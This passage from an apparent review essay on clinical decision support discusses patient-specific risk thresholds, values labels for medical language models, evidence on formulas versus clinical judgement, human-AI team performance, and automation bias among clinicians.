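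The survey shows that some engaged patients object to hidden thresholds, but not how common the objection is among women who attend screening, since members of advocacy groups may care unusually strongly about taking part in decisions. It also does not measure whether respondents would choose different thresholds, or whether A or B would lead to decisions they were happier with later. The wish for a human reader has wider support. The literature review *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* found that patients want AI to support physicians, not replace them. But a human reader can still apply a fixed threshold, as pathway D shows.

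### From one probability to several outcomes

Birch and colleagues make a good case against hiding a threshold, but their argument does not establish that an algorithm should show several quantities. In Pathway A, the software needs to provide only an accurate probability, which is enough once the doctor knows the patient's B and H, as in the lung cancer example.

The case for reporting more quantities also requires that the options differ in more than one outcome and that patients weigh those outcomes differently. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* gives the example of algorithms that recommend the treatment with the longest life expectancy, when a patient may prefer the one with the least pain. Suppose one treatment offers 24 months of life, ten of them in severe pain, and another offers 20 months, two of them in severe pain. Someone who considers a month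 in severe pain worth more than half a month without it should choose the first treatment, and someone who considers it worth less than half should choose the second. Neither can make that choice from life expectancy alone. The earlier decision about anticoagulants also depends on how the patient weighs different outcomes.

Breast screening may also meet these conditions, although Birch and colleagues present it as a question of thresholds. Their proposed questionnaire would include questions about overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble. Suppose two women each have a 15% probability of cancer. The first has a 12% probability of a dangerous cancer and a 3% probability of a harmless one. For the second, the figures are 5% and 10%. A biopsy on a woman without cancer does 1 unit of harm, and finding a dangerous cancer brings 9 units of benefit. If finding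 a harmless cancer also brought 9 units of benefit, the expected gain from a biopsy would be 0.5 for both women. If finding one instead led to needless treatment that did 1 unit of harm, the gain would be 0.2 for the first woman and −0.5 for the second. No threshold on the overall probability of cancer could then recommend a biopsy for the first woman but not the second.

A model that estimated the two probabilities separately would solve this. Developers would struggle to build one, though, because doctors treat most of the cancers they find and so rarely learn which would have stayed harmless.

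Extra categories also require extra value judgements. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (Quintana, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) examines models that sort patients at a hospital in Bangladesh into three grades of dehydration. Three grades require two comparisons, the mildest against the other two and the most severe against the other two, and each comparison can have its own threshold. To express a model's overall usefulness in one measure, the researchers had to weight each comparison by its importance.

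### Objections to using patients' values

Birch and colleagues accept that many patients have no settled view about false positives and that some have never heard of overdiagnosis. They also think someone who usually hates false alarms might want to be cautious on a particular occasion. They therefore want the questionnaire to allow exceptions and to have a sensible default for anyone who has no preference or would rather not state one.

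Even when patients have preferences, measuring them is difficult. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe three common methods. On a rating scale, a person scores a state of health between death and perfect health, which is easy but involves no uncertainty. In a time trade-off, they say how much life they would give up to be well. Someone who considers eight healthy years as good as ten years in the state gives it a utility of 0.8. In a standard gamble, they choose between living in the state for certain and a gamble that results in either normal health or death. If they are indifferent when the chance of normal health is 90%, the utility is 0.9. Yu and colleagues warn that these methods take time, can be biased, and are sensitive to how questions are framed.

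Birch and colleagues propose a simpler questionnaire, modelled on those that financial advisers use. One sample statement is that the patient would rather risk surgical complications from treating a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer. Agreement suggests she considers the missed cancer worse, which puts her threshold below 50%. It does not show whether her threshold is 10% or 25%, so the designers would still have to decide how to turn her answers into a number.

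The best reply is that a rough measurement is often enough. If a patient's threshold could fall anywhere between 10% and 25% depending on how the questions are worded, the wording affects the decision only when her risk is in that range. At a risk of 2% or 60%, the decision is the same whatever the wording. Clinicians could save time by discussing values only with patients whose risk is in or near that range, although a woman who knows that her scan is borderline may answer differently from one who completes a questionnaire before screening. Birch and colleagues admit that tailoring decisions is harder for clinicians than following a preset threshold, and call for training. Pathway B leaves the arithmetic to the software, but someone still has to collect the answers and check that the patient understood the questions.

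A default threshold also reflects values. Designers could take these from population surveys, but Yu and colleagues point out that an individual's preferences may differ from the group's. For patients who never change it, the default works like a fixed threshold, so there is good reason to publish it. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends recording and analysing the occasions when clinicians override a tool, since a pattern may reveal patient preferences that the designers missed. The pattern may also reflect model error or obstacles in the clinic, so designers cannot decide where to move the threshold from overrides alone.

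Personal thresholds also mean that two people with the same risk may receive different care. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* explains that guidelines often use round numbers to keep decisions uniform and easy to apply, but that a round cutoff can expose patients to extra risk when it is far from the best one. Under Birch and colleagues' position, care could still be consistent in the sense that people with the same risk and the same values receive the same care. Their position is less convincing when resources are scarce. If a clinic has few biopsy appointments, giving one to a woman with a very low threshold may delay a biopsy for someone at much higher risk.

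### Labels for the values in clinical AI

Large language models make the problem harder because they can give medical advice in ordinary sentences and may have no explicit threshold to publish. Yu and colleagues discuss a 14-year-old boy who is short for his age and for whom growth hormone treatment would be controversial. They instructed GPT-4 to respond as his doctor, his insurer and his parents in turn, to show how users can steer the same model towards different values. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports on the Human Values Project, in which Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School is testing how closely models' decisions match those of communities in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States.

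Kohane then led *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), which proposed "Values In the Model" labels. The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes the paper as part of the Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE) project. The label would work like a nutrition label on food, stating, for example, whether a system tends towards aggressive or conservative treatment and whether it favours a patient's autonomy over preventing harm. It would also separate values about individual care from those about costs and payment. Developers would supply some of the information, and the rest would come from testing the system on a library of difficult cases. In one case, a young woman with anorexia refuses supplements in hospital. Clinicians split 47% to 53% between protecting her autonomy and preventing imminent harm,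 and 14 language models were also divided.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) provides early data for such labels. Basu gave four models one cancer case and one heart case. Each case came with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements from the patient, such as a wish to put quality of life before length of life. Each model rated the aggressiveness of its own recommendation from 1 to 5. Without a stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. GPT-5.2's rating was 4.0 for the heart case and 3.0 for the cancer case, so Basu concludes that labels would need separate entries for different areas of medicine.

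All four models acknowledged the patient's preferences every time, but their scores moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. That is 13% to 27% of the maximum possible shift of 4 points, as Basu's own index shows, although he also describes it as 3% to 7%. The share of shifts in the direction implied by the patient's statement ranged from 62.5% for Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-R1. The experiment used only two cases, with one run of each, and no clinician checked the scores, so it is a trial of the method and cannot support a ranking of the models.

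Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 physicians and 12 language models a larger set of 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. They tagged each option by whether it promoted or violated four values (autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice) and estimated each physician's and model's priorities from their choices. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. The models were far more consistent, and when asked ten times, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. Most models' priorities fell within the physicians' range, but Chandak and colleagues warn that widespread use of a single model would spread its particular values to many patients.

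These profiles depend on how people classify the options. When other physicians retagged the cases, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the tags, although most disagreements were about whether a value was involved. A label that gave a model's priority for autonomy as a precise figure would hide that disagreement.

Labels could help a hospital choose between products, but they describe a system's general tendencies and give no information about the individual patient. Those tendencies are also harder to correct for than a visible threshold. A doctor who sees a 15% risk and a 10% threshold can replace the 10% with the patient's own threshold of 25%. The doctor cannot work out what a language model would have recommended under the patient's values just from knowing that it tends to recommend aggressive treatment, and Basu's results suggest that stating those values in the prompt is not a reliable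 way to find out.

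## The case for a single number

The strongest argument for a single number is that a display of several quantities leaves people to combine them, which they do badly. Researchers have compared human judgement with formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually been at least as accurate. In recent experiments with AI, people who could overrule a good model often made its answers worse. Defenders of scores add that one number is quicker to use and that some decisions require a ranking.

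### Formulas against clinical judgement

One of the first comparisons between a score and expert judgement concerned parole in Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner a point for every favourable factor on a list of 21, such as having held a job, and added up the points. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the score with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. With a cutoff of ten points, the score was correct for 86% of the men it classed as likely to keep to their parole and 51% of those it classed as likely to violate it. The corresponding figures were 85% and 30% for one psychiatrist and 80% and 51% for the other, and the psychiatrists left some men unclassified.

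The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed about a dozen other such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a formula or a clinician predicts better when both have the same information about a person and only a few outcomes are possible. "Clinical" in this literature means informal judgement by any specialist, including psychologists and admissions staff. Meehl found that the formula was seldom worse and often much better.

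Two later meta-analyses counted the results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies of health and behaviour. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and drew 48 comparisons from the most rigorous of them. The table uses Recht's breakdown of wins and draws.

| | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Clinician better | Average gain in accuracy from the formula |
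|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% | 48% | Under 6% | About 10% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% | 13% |

Formulas have a modest average advantage over clinicians, and in many comparisons the two performed about equally well. But clinicians rarely did better, and applying a formula usually costs much less than an expert's time.

*Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* pools eight studies in which AI and clinicians assessed the same patients. The AI detected 88% of the cancers, compared with 77% for the clinicians, and raised fewer false alarms. The studies did not formally test these differences, and the clinicians' experience varied.

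Recht argues that Meehl's result follows almost by definition from how researchers score the predictions. Take 100 patients whose recorded data are identical, 30 of whom will relapse. Anyone who has only those data must give all of them the same probability. Researchers often score forecasts by the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a relapse as 1 and no relapse as 0. A forecast of 30% gives:

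0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

If 30% of similar patients have an event, forecasting 30% for each of them gives an average squared error of 0.21. Any other single forecast gives a larger error. For example, 10% and 50% both give 0.25. The best forecast is the actual rate among such patients, which a statistical formula is designed to estimate. The estimate is good only if new patients resemble past ones. Recht warns that medical risk tools may stay unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

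Critics of single scores can reply that predicting an outcome is only part of choosing a treatment. A parole board can decide largely from one prediction, because it mainly wants to know whether the man will offend again. A doctor choosing between two antidepressants needs a forecast of recovery and of side effects for each drug, and then must weigh them. A formula may well make each of those forecasts better than the doctor could. Meehl's result therefore supports calculating every quantity in a multidimensional output, and gives no reason to calculate only one. It is a problem for the critics if they then expect the doctor to combine the quantities by intuition.

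### Why inconsistency costs accuracy

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) argues that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and at recording them, but poor at combining them. One reason is that they weigh the same facts differently from case to case.

Suppose two signs, each rated from 0 to 10, matter equally, so a patient's true severity is the average of the two ratings. Doctors should treat anyone whose severity is 5.8 or above. For no good reason, one doctor gives the first sign 70% of the weight in half of her cases and the second sign 70% in the other half, so her weights average to the correct 50% each.

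| | Patient A (signs 8 and 4) | Patient B (signs 4 and 7) |
|---|---|---|
| True severity | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Doctor's rating when she favours the first sign | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Doctor's rating when she favours the second sign | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Average of her two ratings | 6.0 | 5.5 |

A formula with equal weights always recommends treatment for patient A and never for patient B. The doctor's ratings are correct on average, but she makes the wrong decision about each patient half the time.

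A formula fitted to this doctor's past ratings would recover her average weights and so outperform her. Dawes reports the same result with real judges. In one study, 29 clinical psychologists used a personality test to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic. For 26 of them, a formula fitted to the psychologist's judgements was more accurate than the psychologist. The gain was small. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. In a second study, students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, and the same method raised the correlation between predicted and actual grades from 0.33 to 0.50.

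Dawes and a colleague then replaced the judges' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each factor's effect. These formulas did about as well as the imitations, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.51. Equal weights did slightly better, at 0.34 and 0.60. The judges' particular weights therefore contributed little, and most of the improvement came from applying plausible weights consistently. The exact weights often matter little because different weightings of the same factors give similar totals. For two unrelated factors X and Y on the same scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

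Weights estimated from real outcomes can do better than equal weights if there are enough data. Dawes suggests at least 15 to 20 people for each factor. The psychiatric study had about 78 per factor, and its estimated weights reached 0.46 on new cases, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. The Illinois study had nine per factor, and its estimated weights reached only 0.57, slightly below equal weights. This is a good reason to give every item one point, as bedside scores such as CURB-65 do, when developers have few patients to learn from, but a hospital with millions of records has less reason to do so.

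### Separate ratings, combined by rule

The same research also supports recording several dimensions separately. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors coded individual features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity of each. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the coded features predicted survival once a regression combined them. If the doctors had recorded only their overall ratings, nobody could have recovered that information.

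The same method can separate facts from values, as it did in a 1974 dispute over police ammunition in Denver. The police wanted a new bullet, civil liberties groups objected, and both sides argued about each bullet as a whole. Hammond and Adelman instead asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The answers gave three dimensions: stopping someone from firing back, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each dimension, without deciding how much each dimension should count.

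The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the dimensions equally. The highest-scoring bullet was better at stopping people than the one in use and less likely to injure them, and the city council adopted it. The two kinds of harm were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights in effect counted harm twice. But Dawes notes that only eight bullets were worth considering, because for each of the others, some other bullet was better on one dimension and at least as good on the other. Any choice of weights would have led to one of those eight.

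A clinic could handle the earlier decision about anticoagulants in the same way. The patient would say how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke, and software would use that weight to combine the two risks into a single net gain. Both risks would remain visible, and the weight would be the patient's own. This satisfies the weaker version of the critics' claim but conflicts with the stronger one, because software does the weighing. The evidence on inconsistency is a good reason to prefer the weaker version.

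### When the clinician knows something the model doesn't

Meehl himself illustrated the limits of a formula with a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90% figure, and clinicians often feel that they have noticed a similar exception.

Meehl accepted that clinicians might be right to make exceptions to the table, but he wanted to count how often they were. If a clinician says that a patient is different from the people in the table, someone can record such cases and check whether the clinician did better than the table. If not, the clinician should stop making exceptions. The studies in the meta-analyses can't show whether clinicians' exceptions are right when they follow Meehl's rule that the clinician and the formula must have the same information.

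Alur, Raghavan, Shah and colleagues devised a statistical test of whether doctors' decisions help to predict outcomes among patients whose recorded data are alike. They applied it to decisions to admit or discharge emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals use a points score to decide which of these patients can safely go home. Suppose 10% of the patients with a certain score turn out to need hospital treatment. If the figure is 16% in the half whom doctors admit and 4% in the half whom they send home, the doctors have noticed something that the score does not capture.

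The researchers found evidence that the doctors did use information that the score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors overall. Comparing average accuracy, as most of the research since Meehl has done, would have missed this. The finding is a serious objection to replacing the doctor with the score, but it does not show that doctors who see the score will adjust it by the right amount. Dawes's work suggests that it is safer for the doctor to record the observation, or a general impression of the patient, and for a formula to include it as an input when calculating the risk. This works for observations common enough to appear in the data, but the data can't supply the right weight for a truly rare one.

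### Speed, shared language and ranking

The practical arguments for a single number hold even if clinicians are good judges. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that scores standardise decisions and help staff in different parts of the health service communicate. They built software that generates short checklists, which ranked patients about as well as more flexible interpretable models across eight clinical prediction tasks. A checklist can therefore be short without losing much discrimination when there is one outcome to predict.

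One of the checklists predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis. It gives a point for each of four findings:

- lung function at least 15% below the patient's best in the past five years
- lung function at or below 50% of the expected value
- lung function at or below 30% of the expected value
- 15 or more days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 or more at home

Two points mean high risk. A nurse can recalculate the total from the notes, which would be much harder with a model that multiplied age by 0.41. A reviewer can also see that anyone with lung function at or below 30% meets the 50% rule too, and so counts as high-risk on current lung function alone.

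A score can keep these advantages when its components are also shown. A qSOFA score of 2 may reflect low blood pressure and fast breathing in one patient, and confusion and fast breathing in another. The total gives staff a common trigger for action, and naming the items takes only a few more words. Staff who need speed can read the total first and the details later. Showing the components also helps auditors if a rule combines them, because they can check each one. It is much harder to check how a doctor weighed several figures in her head.

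Single scores are harder to criticize when the task is ranking. Dawes points out that when there are more applicants than places, the task is to choose the best of them, and the natural way to do that is to rank them. Organ allocation is the clearest medical example, since a donated heart can go to only one person. Suppose candidate A has a 20% chance of surviving the next year without a transplant and a 60% chance with one, while candidate B's chances are 50% and 95%. A is in greater danger, but B would gain more, 45 percentage points against 40. These four figures alone do not settle who gets the heart. If surgeons weighed danger against benefit privately, the choice could depend on which surgeon was on duty.

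A published formula treats similar patients alike and gives people something definite to dispute. In 1970 Dawes proposed a points system for dividing fellowship cuts between departments at the University of Oregon, and was told that human judgement could not be systematised. Six months later the committee making the cuts adopted such a system, having realised that it could not defend cuts made by intuition.

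Even here, a ranking does not replace the separate quantities. Designers need them to choose the formula, and reviewers need them to notice if it ranks people by the wrong thing, as the algorithm that predicted costs did. Candidate B also needs them to decide whether to accept a transplant, because a position on a waiting list does not indicate the chance of surviving the operation.

### Clinicians with AI against AI alone

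Giving clinicians more figures to interpret may be the wrong remedy if their contribution makes a model's answer worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23.

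The result depended heavily on which partner was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks and saw both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
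| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In almost all of the 106 experiments reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Overruling the AI improves accuracy only if the person fixes more wrong answers than they introduce. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake introduced four more wrong answers per 100 than they fixed, while people identifying birds in photos fixed 17 more than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

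*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. The second error is the double counting described earlier, because a model and a radiologist who look at the same scan share much of their evidence.

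Other researchers dispute how general these losses are. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses all 74 papers behind the 2024 result and attributes the negative average to too little attention to human learning in the experiments. This matters in medicine, where a doctor may use the same tool for years and learn what happened to the patients.

The average results have not reversed in newer studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the estimates may contain errors. The analysis excludes simple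 predictive models and rule-based aids, so it is only indirect evidence about tools like PREVENT.

The best-known medical example is a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts, held on to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions.

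Access to a model has helped physicians in other trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), those with GPT-4 also took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI, whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but again not clearly better than the AI alone. In *RareLens* (2026), which tests a system for rare diseases, physicians improved with the system's help but still did worse than the system alone.

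The pattern is weaker elsewhere. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* finds no significant difference between assisted physicians and AI alone, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large advantage for either. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports a sensitivity of 89% for AI alone, 88% for readers with AI and 83% for readers without it, although only three studies tested readers with AI. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* concludes that AI alone is not consistently better than experienced radiologists, and that assistance gives a more consistent benefit.

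These results bear mainly on who should make the final decision, and only indirectly on how many quantities an output should show. GPT-4 writes in ordinary sentences and can discuss several diagnoses, so its lead over physicians is not evidence for single scores. Written cases also supply all the relevant information, which removes any advantage a doctor might gain from examining the patient. A more direct challenge to the critics comes from the 2024 analysis, in which showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show that the explanations caused those gains.

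In the 2026 analysis, results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That fits Dawes's view that experts should collect and code the evidence and leave the arithmetic to a formula.

### Which tasks the case covers

The case for a single number is strongest when staff must rank people for something scarce. It is also strong when one outcome matters, the response to it is the same for everyone, and the records contain most of the relevant facts. For example, a nurse checking a ward for patients who are getting worse needs to know whom to see first, and a consistent score will probably help her more than weighing six vital signs afresh at each bed.

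The case for a single number is much weaker when the choice is between treatments that differ in several outcomes, such as whether to take an anticoagulant. A formula should still calculate the risk of each outcome, and it can combine them if the patient supplies the weights. The research on prediction gives reason to doubt that a busy doctor will combine the risks consistently from one patient to the next, but it doesn't justify hiding the separate risks from the patient or letting the formula's designers choose the weights.

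## Automation bias among clinicians

Answers get worse when people overrule an AI that is better than they are, as happened in many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. People can also defer to a machine that is wrong. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a case involving an order for Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. A member of the pharmacy staff instead accepted diltiazem, a heart drug with a similar name, in the computerised order system. A nurse later noticed that the dispensing cabinet's screen disagreed with a handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, and trusted the screen.

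The nurse showed automation bias by setting aside the correct handwritten entry, which should have outweighed what was on the screen. Without such contrary evidence, following a computer's advice is often sensible, even though it sometimes leads to mistakes.

### Commission and omission

In an error of commission, the clinician acts on a wrong output, as the nurse did. Clinicians have many chances to make this error with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, because the machine often prints a suggested diagnosis beside the tracing. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted the computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm and clotting.

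In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the software did not flag it. For example, a radiologist might overlook a small tumour on a mammogram where the software marked nothing. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Omissions are harder to trace afterwards because the record contains no wrong advice.

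### Errors that look similar

Several other patterns can lead to the same mistakes. The cases in this table are hypothetical.

| | What happens | Case |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation bias** | The clinician gives an automated output more weight than the evidence supports | An ECG machine prints "normal", and the doctor sends the patient home despite a clear abnormality on the tracing |
| **Anchoring** | An early impression from any source pulls later judgements towards it | A paramedic suggests a panic attack, and the doctor sticks to that after a blood test points to a clot |
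| **Complacency** | A busy person stops checking a system that usually works | A nurse with six patients stops looking at an infusion pump and does not notice that it is running too fast |
| **Alert fatigue** | After many useless warnings, the clinician dismisses a useful one | A doctor who has closed 40 drug warnings today also closes the one about a dangerous interaction |
| **Rational trust** | The clinician follows an aid that is usually better than she is, with no sign that it is wrong this time | A family doctor accepts a "normal" result from software that reads retinal scans better than she does, and it has missed a rare disease |

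Anchoring overlaps with automation bias because an AI's suggestion can be the anchor. Researchers could separate the two by giving doctors the same wrong suggestion, telling some that it came from a computer and others that it came from a colleague. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), cites a roughly similar experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which participants tended to trust an automated aid more than a human one.

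Complacency depends more on workload. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The nurse with the infusion pump may need fewer patients, while the doctor with the ECG was already looking at the evidence and needs a reason to believe it. Alert fatigue instead makes clinicians more likely to ignore the machine, and the same doctor can suffer from both in one shift.

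Rational trust is the hardest to tell apart from bias, because it also produces errors after bad advice. If a doctor gets a yes/no diagnosis right 80% of the time, an aid gets it right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases, and the aid will be right in 180 of those. If the doctor can't tell when the aid is wrong, she should side with it every time, even though this turns 80 of her correct answers into wrong ones.

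Alberdi (2009) similarly objects to the word "complacency", arguing that many of the errors it describes may result from complex decision-making under uncertainty. A mistake after bad advice is evidence of bias only if the clinician had, or could easily have found, information that should have changed her mind. Most experiments don't establish this for each case, so their figures for automation bias probably include some errors that resulted from reasonable trust.

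### What average accuracy hides

Suppose an aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and wrong in the other 100, and clinicians working alone are right in 80% of each group. With the aid, they are right in 92% of the 900 and 50% of the 100.

| Correct answers | Aid right (900 cases) | Aid wrong (100 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| With the aid | 828 | 50 | 878 |
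| Change | +108 | −30 | +78 |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 87.8%, but accuracy falls by 30 percentage points on the cases the aid gets wrong. At least 30 patients receive a wrong diagnosis that they would have avoided if the clinicians had worked alone. A trial that reported only overall accuracy would miss this harm and count the aid as a clear success, because the aid is wrong in only a tenth of cases.

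The aid may still be worth having. It adds 108 correct answers in one group and removes 30 in the other, so it does more good than harm unless each lost answer matters more than 3.6 times as much as each one gained. If the clinicians kept responding the same way, the aid would have to be wrong in more than about 29% of cases for their average accuracy to drop below 80%. The error rate could get that high if a hospital used a model on patients very unlike those in its development data.

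The size of the automation bias that researchers find depends on how they measure it. The most direct way is to compare clinicians who receive wrong advice with clinicians who receive none on the same cases. In the example, this gives a fall in accuracy of 30 points. The unaided group is essential because the aid may err on cases that people also find hard. If unaided clinicians had got only 55% of these cases right, the fall would have been 5 points.

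Some researchers measure automation bias by asking each clinician for an answer before and after seeing the algorithm's advice, and counting how often a correct answer becomes a wrong one. Goddard considers this the clearest measure because it leaves out clinicians who would have been wrong anyway. However, clinicians who have already committed to an answer may respond to the advice differently from those who see it immediately.

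Other studies compare wrong advice with right advice. In the example, that gap is 42 points (92% minus 50%), but only 30 of those points come from the harm of bad advice, and the other 12 come from the benefit of good advice.

### Experiments up to 2023

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies from health care and other fields. The fuller version in Goddard's thesis began with 13,821 papers and included 74. Only four studies, all from health care, were similar enough to pool. Three tested computer readings of ECGs, and the fourth tested whether nurses noticed errors in computer-generated drug orders as well as they did in handwritten ones.

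Clinicians made errors in 231 of 427 cases (54%) when the computer output was wrong, and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. After allowing for differences between the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong output raised the risk of an error by 26% (95% interval 11% to 44%). The 42% rate suggests that clinicians would have made most of the errors that occurred with wrong output even without the computer.

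Wrong advice affected treatment choices as well as diagnoses. In one of the ECG studies, by Southern and colleagues, 17 of the 56 doctors who saw a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 doctors who did not see the reading.

Goddard also found four studies that recorded clinicians' answers before and after they used a computer aid or an electronic information source. Clinicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of these studies, by Westbrook and colleagues, 7% of answers went from correct to wrong, but the share of correct answers still rose from 29% to 50%, so about 28% must have gone from wrong to correct. These rates are hard to apply to any particular product because the studies rarely reported how often the aid was right.

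In the best-known AI experiment from this period, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Before each rating, they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

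| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

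The table does not show how much bad advice lowered accuracy because, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers acknowledged that they had not measured how the radiologists performed without AI. Part of each gap therefore comes from correct suggestions raising accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use. In the main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

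Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured clinicians' accuracy with and without AI. They gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. The clinicians assessed two cases without AI, then three with a standard AI model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

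Clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, and the 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. The explanations did not restore clinicians' accuracy, even though they made the models' fault visible. They highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

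### Language models and newer reading software

Large language models give advice in fluent sentences, which might make their errors more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but says the studies it found had not tested it directly. Researchers have, however, tested what happens when a language model's advice contains errors.

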